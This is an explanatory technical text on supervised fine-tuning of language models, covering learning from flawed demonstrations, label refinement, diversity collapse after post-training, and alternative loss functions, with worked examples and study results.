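*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a more recent attempt at Anthropic to close the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and the best method recovered 23% of the performance gap between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 97% within five days. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so correct labels did guide the search. When the team adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the gain was 0.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from noise.

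### What a model can learn from wrong solutions

In some experiments, a model improves even though every demonstration it is trained on ends in a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemma-2-27B to write step-by-step solutions, which they sorted by whether the final answer was correct. They trained smaller models on each group and, for comparison, on correct solutions written by people. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored at most 17% after training on the human solutions and up to 23% after training on the model-written ones. Even the model-written solutions with wrong answers gave better results than the human ones.

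Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons. The wrong solutions often contain correct steps, as they may have in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, and text written by a similar model is easier for the student to learn. To test the second reason, they had a model paraphrase the human solutions, and performance improved. Other examples can also outweigh a modest error in one step, whereas an error of logic can invalidate every step after it.

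The correctness of demonstrations matters more on some tasks than on others. In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, training on wrong solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from nearly zero to 16%, but training on correct ones raised it to 36%. The other two models showed similar gaps. Chandra and colleagues report the best test score reached during training, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

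Several other experiments show that wrong model-written solutions can be useful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), students trained on 25,778 incorrect solutions from Qwen3-4B got most of the improvement in mathematics that others got from 22,222 correct ones. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 wrong solutions were about as effective as 50 right ones. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that correct solutions alone worked better on easy problems, while a mixture of correct and incorrect ones worked slightly better on hard ones.

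These students outperformed the demonstrations they saw, but not necessarily the demonstrator. Gemma-2-27B is much stronger than Gemma-2-2B and could solve many of the problems whose failed attempts became training data. The experiments also concern reasoning, where a student can learn a method from a flawed demonstration and then apply it correctly, whereas a one-line answer with a wrong date or dose shows no method to learn.

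### Using the model to repair its demonstrations

If the student is better than its demonstrations, its own answers could replace the worst of them. Iterative label refinement is based on this idea, and tests of the method used both models and people as demonstrators. In the first set of tests, Gemma 2B taught Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B taught Llama 3 70B, to solve school mathematics problems. Gemma 2B also taught Llama 3 70B to write database queries and Mistral 7B to follow instructions while refusing dangerous ones. Every student outperformed its teacher after SFT, but each also learned some of the teacher's mistakes and did much worse than it would have with correct demonstrations.

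Preference training did not close this gap. The developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. DPO brought little or no improvement when a small, unreliable model chose the preferred answers. It helped when the choices were always correct, even though the student had started from the same flawed demonstrations. DPO has a setting that limits how far the student can move from its starting point. With unreliable choices, a loose limit let the student learn the small model's errors, and a tight one prevented the large changes needed to correct the demonstrators' errors.

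Iterative label refinement uses the same unreliable choices to edit the training data instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see, because on its own half it might repeat mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
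4. Replace demonstrations where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the edited data, and repeat the process if needed.

A judge who is right more than half the time improves the data as long as the new answers are at least as good as the old ones on average. Suppose the new answer corrects an error on 20% of prompts and introduces one on 10%, and the judge picks the right answer 60% of the time. If the judge's preferred answer is always used, the data gain 12 percentage points of accuracy and lose 4. With the two shares reversed, they gain 6 and lose 8, so the same judge makes the data worse. Errors shared by the student and the judge can also make the data worse. If the student gives the sea-level time for boiling eggs at high altitude and the judge prefers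 that answer, the method may overwrite the few correct demonstrations.

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings with model demonstrators, though the gains were modest. With Gemma 2B as teacher and Mistral 7B as student on mathematics, all scores for both methods were between about 35% and 39%. Refinement also beat DPO on the instruction-following task in the human study, where people wrote and compared answers under time pressure and the student was Llama 3 70B. However, GPT-4o judged this comparison, and refinement replaces human writing with model writing, so a bias toward model writing may account for some of the advantage.

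### Choosing between the most likely answer and a random draw

Lowering the sampling temperature can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on hard questions. Suppose each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and demonstrators are right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions and 20% of the time on the other 30%. A model that reproduces these frequencies is right 62% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. If it always chooses the more common answer, its overall accuracy rises to 70%, but its accuracy on the harder questions falls from 20% to zero.

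A small set of questions with independently checked answers can show whether the demonstrators' errors on a topic are mostly scattered or shared. If accuracy rises as the sampling temperature falls, the errors are mostly scattered, and choosing the most likely answer is sensible. If accuracy falls instead, a common misconception has become the model's most likely answer, and it is better to improve the data or draw several answers and test them. Each topic needs a separate comparison, since a gain in arithmetic could hide a loss in medicine.

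Lowering the temperature after training is also safer than keeping only the majority's answers beforehand. A developer who discovers a shared error can raise the temperature again and may still find the correct answer among the samples. If the correct answer was in the minority, a vote before training would have removed it from the demonstrations.

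## Does fine-tuning on demonstrations narrow a model's answers, and why?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually narrows a model's answers. The best-supported cause is that the demonstrations vary less than the model's pretraining text. Training for many epochs on one answer per prompt can narrow the answers further, as can preference training and reinforcement learning. Some of the narrowing is an improvement, because the lost answers include wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on other models' answers. When researchers fine-tuned models on many people's answers to the same questions, the models that had given a narrow range of answers gave more varied ones.

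### How much variety Olmo 3 lost

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of a model's answers to the same prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines when this happens by comparing 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Each version had 7 billion parameters and wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values.

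The main measure of variety uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then takes the average distance between answers. Another measure turns these distances into an effective number of different answers. The remaining two count distinct word sequences and check whether answers contradict each other. On the main measure, the stages of training changed variety as follows, in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety:

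| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | not used |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The demonstrators were mostly other models. Think, the version that reasons in writing before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct, which answers directly, learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations.

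The figure for Instruct is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had kept only 38% of the original variety. The second round of SFT raised that to 62%. The same loss function therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another.

The answers became less varied in meaning. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the pretrained model to about 1.8 in the finished models. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told much the same story in different words. Suppressing Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the narrowing must be in the weights and not just in the answer format.

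RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions solved only 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. All the models ran at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the pretrained model, so the comparison may understate how varied the pretrained model's answers are in normal use.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones?

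A model's answers become less varied when it stops making many different mistakes, and that loss of variety is harmless. To separate this effect from genuine narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the average distance fell by 0.20 between all answers during training and by 0.10 between correct answers, they would count half of the loss as genuine narrowing, because that half remains after the wrong answers are removed.

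| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The low figures for programming probably understate the narrowing, because a measure of meaning designed for ordinary text can miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead, Think's solutions were much more alike than the pretrained model's.

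Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to draw several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%). On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

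### How much variety can an accurate model keep?

Board games allow a more exact test, because a program can work out every best move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three harder variants. A solver program provided the demonstrations, but it searched the largest game only to a limited depth.

If a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are best, and a model chooses a best move with probability $p$, its entropy cannot exceed

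$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\ln k + (1-p)\ln(n-k)$$

where $h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the choice between a best move and a worse one. A model reaches this ceiling by spreading its probability evenly over the best moves and evenly over the others. With six legal moves, three of them best, a model that picks at random is right half the time and has an entropy of 1.79. At 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 1.42, and at 100% it is still 1.10, the entropy of an even choice among the three best moves. Perfect play therefore leaves room for more than half of the original entropy.

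The fine-tuned models lost far more variety than accuracy required. In most runs, variety fell sharply during the first few epochs, before the models had become accurate. Models that wrote out their reasoning and were trained on only one best move per position ended up with almost no variety. Sha and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of eight sampled moves per position, which tends to underestimate it, so some of the apparent loss may come from the measurement.

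That can't explain the difference between two versions of the training data, since the researchers measured both in the same way. Both versions covered the same positions with the same number of examples, but one showed a single best move for each position and the other showed all the best moves. Training on all the best moves kept the model closer to the ceiling throughout. However, the model that answered directly was often less accurate after this training. The model that wrote out its reasoning was fairly accurate and kept some variety.

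In the single-move data, the solver always gave the first best move on its list, so the demonstrator was deterministic. It was also optimal in the games it could solve completely. A model that copied it perfectly would have had an entropy of zero. The model lost its variety because it learned this data well. A person who knows that three moves are equally good would have to add the other two to the data.

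### Why longer training can solve fewer problems

Narrowing can also hurt when a question has only one right answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems with human-written answers. At first they used only the final answers, without the working. They then counted how many of 500 new problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

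| Epochs | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training helped someone who takes the first answer and hurt someone who can check thousands.

One column can rise while another falls because the average success rate depends on how a model's chances are spread across problems. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, it succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a single problem, a higher $p$ raises this probability for every $N$. But suppose there are two problems, and one model always solves the first and never the second, while another has a 10% chance on each. With one attempt per problem, they average 50% and 10%. With 22 attempts, the first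 model still averages 50%, but the second averages about 90%.

As fine-tuning progressed, Llama assigned a higher probability to its top answer with each epoch, but by the end only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. Easy problems seem to have been part of the cause. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones was already reducing the chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed.

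The effect was much milder when the model trained on full worked solutions. Success with 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. This is possibly because many different solutions can lead to the same final answer, so learning one solution makes the model less confident in one answer. The large losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on modern reasoning data, which nearly always includes worked solutions.

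### A loss that covers every mode

These results are puzzling at first because training with the log loss minimises the forward KL divergence from the data, which should make a model too varied, if anything.

An example shows where that expectation comes from. Suppose we ask many cooks how long they boil an egg. Half like runny yolks and answer about 5 minutes, and half like firm yolks and answer about 11. Each group's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute. We then fit a model that can only produce a single bell curve to all the answers.

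Under the forward divergence, the best curve has the same mean and variance as all the answers together. The mean is 8 minutes and the variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 minutes. Under the reverse divergence, the best curve sits almost exactly on one of the two peaks, and both peaks give an equally good fit.

| | Answers from 7 to 9 minutes | Answers from 10 to 12 minutes | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
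|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooks | 2% | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad curve (mean 8, standard deviation 3.2) | 25% | 16% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve (mean 5, standard deviation 1) | 2% | 0% | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The broad curve covers both groups, but a quarter of its answers lie around 8 minutes, which hardly any cooks recommend. ALVINN had a similar problem at a fork in the road. The narrow curve gives only sensible answers but leaves out the times that produce a firm yolk. This is why people call the forward divergence mode covering and the reverse one mode seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

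Unlike a bell curve, a language model can give "5" and "11" half the probability each, which makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) simulated both kinds of model in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their single-peaked model behaved as in the table, but their flexible model recovered both peaks under either divergence.

So the direction of the divergence explains little about a model that can fit its target. The target matters more, and in SFT the target is the set of collected answers. A model can cover every mode of that set and still miss a good answer that nobody wrote down.

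### When the demonstrations are narrower than the model

If SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its data, it should widen some models and narrow others. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with human answers. They measured variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are the same. If demonstrators suggest nuts and apricots equally often, $C$ is 0.50. For a model that says nuts 90% of the time, it is 0.82. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

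$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

for demonstrators $p$ and a model $q$. In the snack example, the difference is 0.32 and the limit is 0.71. A model whose forward divergence from its demonstrators approaches zero must also approach their variety.

The researchers then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. The researchers also fine-tuned models on human-written solutions to coding problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. Some models initially wrote more varied programs than people did and others wrote less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

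These conditions are favourable because surveys and coding sites collect many answers to the same question, and SFT data for assistants rarely has that many. The chat models had also already been through post-training, so the study doesn't show how human demonstrations would change a model that has only been pretrained.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied that starting point with demonstrations written largely by models. They pretrained three small models and fine-tuned them for one epoch on the SFT data from Tülu 3. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled eight features of each story, including its main character, location and genre. The average entropy of these labels fell from 8.56 to 6.88 in the largest model (2.5 billion parameters).

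Variety fell further as the number of training examples grew, and the models that best predicted held-out demonstrations wrote the least varied stories. The demonstrations were probably uniform, and the models learned this uniformity. If the problem had been too little data, more examples should have helped. In a controlled test that supports this explanation, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on about 200,000 synthetic stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's own stories were less varied in topic when the training data covered fewer topics.

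The survey and story results are therefore consistent. More data widened the range of the models' answers in the survey study, where people varied more than most of the chat models did, and narrowed it in the story study, where the Tülu 3 answers varied less than pretraining text.

Larger models seem to lose more variety, but the evidence is weaker. Springer and colleagues compared released pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Variety rose with size in the pretrained versions but fell in the chat versions. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. The chat versions had been through preference training as well as SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations. In the three models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, ordinary SFT lowered the entropy by 1.38,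 1.83 and 1.68, from smallest to largest, so the loss did not rise steadily with size. A greater loss in larger models is still plausible, because they can fit uniform data more closely.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change a model's answers to questions the data did not cover. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group, and the target answer always came from the same side. Within a small fraction of the first epoch, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training data. Because these questions were new, the models must have learned a general preference rather than memorised answers.

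*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes two ways fine-tuning could narrow a model's answers. The model may fail to learn rare patterns in a small fine-tuning set, and it may forget alternatives it learned in pretraining. Forgetting fits the results on one-sided questions well. Failing to learn rare patterns makes a model narrower than its demonstrations, so more varied data alone would not fully correct the narrowing.

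### One answer per prompt, many times over

SFT datasets usually give each prompt one answer, and *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) describes this as the standard set-up for training on worked solutions. As the one-hot gradient showed, nothing then stops training from raising that answer's probability on its prompt. Repeated training on the same answers is the most likely explanation for the mathematics results, where success over thousands of attempts fell with each epoch. The board-game models also trained on the same data repeatedly, for 12 to 18 epochs.

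Random variation in small datasets narrows models too. Suppose demonstrators suggest nuts and apricots equally often, but by chance one small sample contains 70% nuts and another contains 70% apricots. A model trained on either sample has a collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) of $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. The two models average out to an even split, which has a collision probability of only 0.5. Skobelev and colleagues show that this kind of variation between training runs always raises the average collision probability. But if the pretrained model's answers are too varied, fine-tuning on a small dataset may leave them that way.

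Repetition cannot explain all of the narrowing. Springer and colleagues trained for a single epoch, and Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs on more than two million examples, which gives much less opportunity for memorising. In large datasets like these, the uniformity of the demonstrations is the better explanation. Repetition matters most when developers train for many epochs on a small, carefully chosen dataset, where it can also raise average scores, as Kopiczko and colleagues found with worked solutions.

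None of these studies measures what happens when a freshly pretrained model is trained as an assistant on answers written by people, as InstructGPT was. Forty contractors' answers probably vary more than those of two related models, but screening, shared instructions and a house style would make them more alike. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more than two models as demonstrators when variety matters, although they have not tested the effect of the number of demonstrators separately from other differences in the data.

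### What preference training and reinforcement learning add

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

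$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Inserting this policy into the first formula turns it into

$$\tau\ln Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy being trained, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$. Many people blame the loss of variety on the mode-seeking habit of this divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible model can match $\pi^*$, and that the trouble is usually $\pi^*$ itself. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

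$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\tau}$$

Suppose the starting model suggests nuts and apricots equally often, and a reward model gives nuts 1.0 and apricots 0.9. With $\tau=0.1$, the best policy suggests nuts 2.7 times as often as apricots. With $\tau=0.01$, the ratio is about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues say 0.001 is commonly used, and at that value the policy would never suggest apricots in practice, because of a difference of only 0.1 in reward that could easily be an error in the reward model.

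When two answers get equal rewards, their starting ratio stays the same whatever the value of $\tau$. For example, if nuts start at 60%, apricots at 30% and ice cream at 10%, and only ice cream gets no reward, a weak penalty leads to 67% nuts and 33% apricots. The best policy under reinforcement learning therefore preserves any imbalance that SFT left between equally good answers, even if one is a thousand times as likely as the other.

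Without the penalty, the imbalance can grow even when the rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the model's score for each answer changes in proportion to the answer's current probability times its advantage. Nuts start out more likely than apricots, so they gain more from the same advantage and their lead grows. In the example, their equations give a rise in the ratio of nuts to apricots from 2:1 to about 10:1 by the time ice cream has fallen from 10% to 0.1%. The drift slows as the bad answers disappear, because both good answers then have almost no advantage over the average. Even if collapse is inevitable, it may therefore take longer than any real training run.

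A penalty that is too weak causes a different problem if the model cannot represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward then outweighs closeness to the starting model, so a policy that gives a few safe answers scores higher than one that covers more good answers but makes occasional mistakes. The safe policy resembles the narrow bell curve in the egg example.

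Olmo 3 lost less variety than the theory predicts. Its reinforcement learning had no such penalty, yet on average RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety and Think regained a little. The changes differed widely between models and tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety from Instruct. DPO, which aims at the same best policy, removed 23% from Instruct but only 4% from Think, which had little left after SFT. Both models finished with about a third of the original variety, so the amount that a later stage removes depends heavily on how much SFT has already removed.

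GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a small correction to the rewards. Answers above a chosen quality threshold get a bonus if the starting model rarely gave them. The bonus is just large enough to make all good answers equally likely. With $\tau=0.1$, apricots would need a bonus of $0.1\ln 2$, or about 0.07, to become as likely as nuts. The correction works only if the reward separates good answers from bad ones, and it cannot help with answers the model never produces during training.

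### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss during SFT by separating what an answer is about from how well the model writes it. If $z$ stands for the subject matter of an answer, such as its topic, place and characters, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

SFT normally changes both factors. Ideally, it would improve the second, which covers how the model responds once the subject is fixed, and leave the first as broad as it was after pretraining. Their method, annotation-anchored training, works in three steps:

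1. During pretraining, a language model adds short tags before each passage, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". The model being trained learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, each demonstration also has tags, but they don't count towards the loss. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, and training does not push it to predict the demonstrators' choice of tags.
3. When the finished model receives a prompt, it first draws its own tags and then writes an answer to match.

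A model asked for a story may therefore draw Baghdad one time and somewhere else the next, even if most stories in the SFT data take place in the same sort of village. The average entropy of the story labels shows how well this worked:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretrained model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
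| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, the method prevented about 85% of the loss of variety. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed (62.3% on average, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT), and a model acting as judge rated the method's stories about the same as, or higher than, equally varied stories from ordinary SFT. The last row of the table shows that drawing tags before answering is essential.

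The main drawback is that the tags must be included from pretraining. Adding them only at the SFT stage left variety close to that of ordinary SFT, so developers can't apply the method to a model already pretrained without them. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, and the tags suit stories better than proofs. Changing the loss function is an easier way to preserve variety during SFT.

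### When narrowing is welcome

A pretrained model's answers are varied partly because many of them are bad, and developers use SFT to make the bad ones rare. On GSM8K, the pretrained Olmo 3 was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the finished Think model was right 93% of the time. A model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike. Someone who asks for only one story gets a better one and doesn't see how similar the model's other stories would be.

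Narrowing is harmless when only one answer is right and the model has learned it. It does harm when the model has narrowed to a wrong answer, when someone wants several ideas, or when people reasonably disagree. On prompts about contested values, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety. Many people use the same model, so an answer that seems fine to each of them can still give them all the same point of view.

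A narrow default is easier to defend if users can override it. For example, an assistant might reasonably suggest a recipe with cheese until the user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training also gradually weakened models' ability to follow such overrides. With enough training, models kept choosing the trained side even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other. In most of these cases, they could no longer identify which answer belonged to which side. Further training on only that identification task restored much of their ability to follow overrides and mostly preserved the default, so a model can have a strong default and still follow instructions to depart from it.

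Variety also helps developers, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) changed the SFT loss to protect variety at tokens with several plausible options. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, average scores on eight mathematics tests were 2.06 percentage points higher for a small Llama model and 1.20 points higher for a Qwen model than after ordinary SFT. These modest gains suggest that protecting variety during SFT can make reinforcement learning more effective.

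## How can the loss allow for answers other than the one observed?

The loss can allow for other answers if its target gives them some probability instead of assigning all of it to the observed token. Methods that do this often beat ordinary SFT on mathematics, but their ranking changes from study to study. Several of them give less weight to a demonstrated token when the model assigns it a low probability. This protects the model from bad demonstrations but also slows its learning of new facts. Nearly all the tests used model-written demonstrations.

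### Two choices behind every target

Xie and colleagues describe the target at each token as a mixture:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,A$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the one-hot target for the observed token $y$, $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much to trust that token, and $A$ is a distribution that allocates the remaining probability. A method therefore has to choose how much to trust the demonstrator and which alternatives to favour.

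A loss trains the model towards a target even when its formula doesn't include one. The log loss's gradient with respect to the token scores is the model's probabilities minus the target. Subtracting any other loss's gradient from the model's probabilities therefore gives that loss's implied target, $Q_k = \pi_k - g_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to that token's score.

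Probability weighting is a good example. It multiplies each token's log loss by the model's current probability for that token, $\pi_y$, and treats the multiplier as a constant. The gradient shrinks by the same factor:

$$g_k = \pi_y\,(\pi_k - \mathbf 1[k=y])$$

Subtracting this from $\pi_k$ gives

$$Q_y = \pi_y + (1-\pi_y)\,\pi_y, \qquad Q_k = (1-\pi_y)\,\pi_k \;\text{ for every other token}$$

This is the mixture with $\gamma = \pi_y$ and with the model's own current probabilities as $A$. The $A$ part adds nothing to the gradient, because the model already matches those probabilities.

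The table applies five methods to the snack example from the first section, where the demonstrator wrote "Dried". The model gave "Dried" a probability of 0.05 and "Nuts" a probability of 0.40. Two of the methods have a strength setting $\lambda$, which is 0.1 here.

| Method | Trust in the observed token | Where the rest goes | Target for "Dried" | Target for "Nuts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | Nowhere | 1 | 0 |
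| Label smoothing | $1-\lambda$ | Evenly over all tokens | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| Reference-model penalty | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | The model as it was before training | 0.914 | 0.036 |
| Entropy weighting | The model's entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | The model's current probabilities | 0.889 | 0.047 |
| Probability weighting | $\pi_y$ | The model's current probabilities | 0.098 | 0.380 |

Label smoothing and the reference-model penalty fix the target in advance, so the loss reaches its minimum before the model becomes certain of the observed answer. Label smoothing spreads probability evenly across the alternatives. With a real vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it would give "Nuts" a probability of less than one in a million, the same as any nonsense token. The reference-model penalty instead favours answers to which the pretrained model already assigned high probability.

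The last two rows both respond to the model's uncertainty, but they give opposite results for "Dried". The trust under entropy weighting is high when the model is undecided, as it is here. If the model had given "Nuts" 94% and the other three tokens 2% each, the trust would fall from 0.88 to 0.21. Probability weighting depends only on the observed token's probability, so the trust in "Dried" is low however undecided the model is.

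### Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

Probability weighting is better known as dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, while SFT averages over demonstrations. To write the SFT gradient as an average over the model's answers, you reward exact matches with the demonstration and divide by the model's probability for them. A token with a probability of 0.1% then has a weight of 1,000. Wu and colleagues see this as a distorted reward that makes training unstable, so DFT cancels the division by multiplying by the probability.

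The factor of 1,000 makes up for how rarely the model would write the token itself, though, so it isn't a distortion for a learner that is meant to copy its demonstrator. Removing it changes the aim of training. Because $\pi_y \nabla \ln \pi_y = \nabla \pi_y$, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens instead of their average log probability. Suppose demonstrators suggest nuts 60% of the time and apricots 40%. A model that copies these shares gives the demonstrated answer an average probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while a model that always suggests nuts gives it 0.60. With enough fresh demonstrations, the log loss leads to the first model and DFT to the second.

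Although DFT puts less weight on fitting unlikely tokens, in the long run it allows less variety than ordinary SFT. It favors the most common answer among the demonstrators, and has the same strengths and weaknesses as a low sampling temperature.

DFT is also very slow to raise the probability of tokens that start out unlikely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the observed one starts with a probability of 0.1%. With a step size of 1 on the scores, ordinary SFT raises it above 50% in 4 steps, while DFT needs about 500.

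In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a mathematics dataset. All five had a higher average score with DFT than with ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 31.6% with DFT and to 18.0% with SFT, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 11.0% with DFT and to 6.3% with SFT. These scores come from sampling at temperature 1, which favours a method that sharpens the model's distribution, so lowering the temperature of the SFT models might have produced part of the same gain.

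The later *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that DFT improves results in some reasoning domains but is unstable in other tasks, and adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. In the mixture, the trust becomes $\pi_y/(\pi_y+\lambda)$ and the remaining weight goes to the pretrained model's probabilities. An unlikely token still gets little trust, but the penalty now limits how far the model drifts.

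### Using success to set the weights

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply by the model's probability, but they divide by the demonstrator's. Their starting point is that developers usually filter demonstrations and keep only the successful ones. If $r(y)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution before filtering, the model's expected reward is

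$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\,r(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[r(y)\ln \pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The inequality follows from $x \ge 1 + \ln x$. The right-hand side is the objective of SFT on the successful demonstrations, so this training raises a lower bound on the reward. The bound loosens as training makes the model less like the demonstrator. Importance-weighted SFT keeps it tighter by multiplying each example's loss by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q$ is a distribution that follows the current model.

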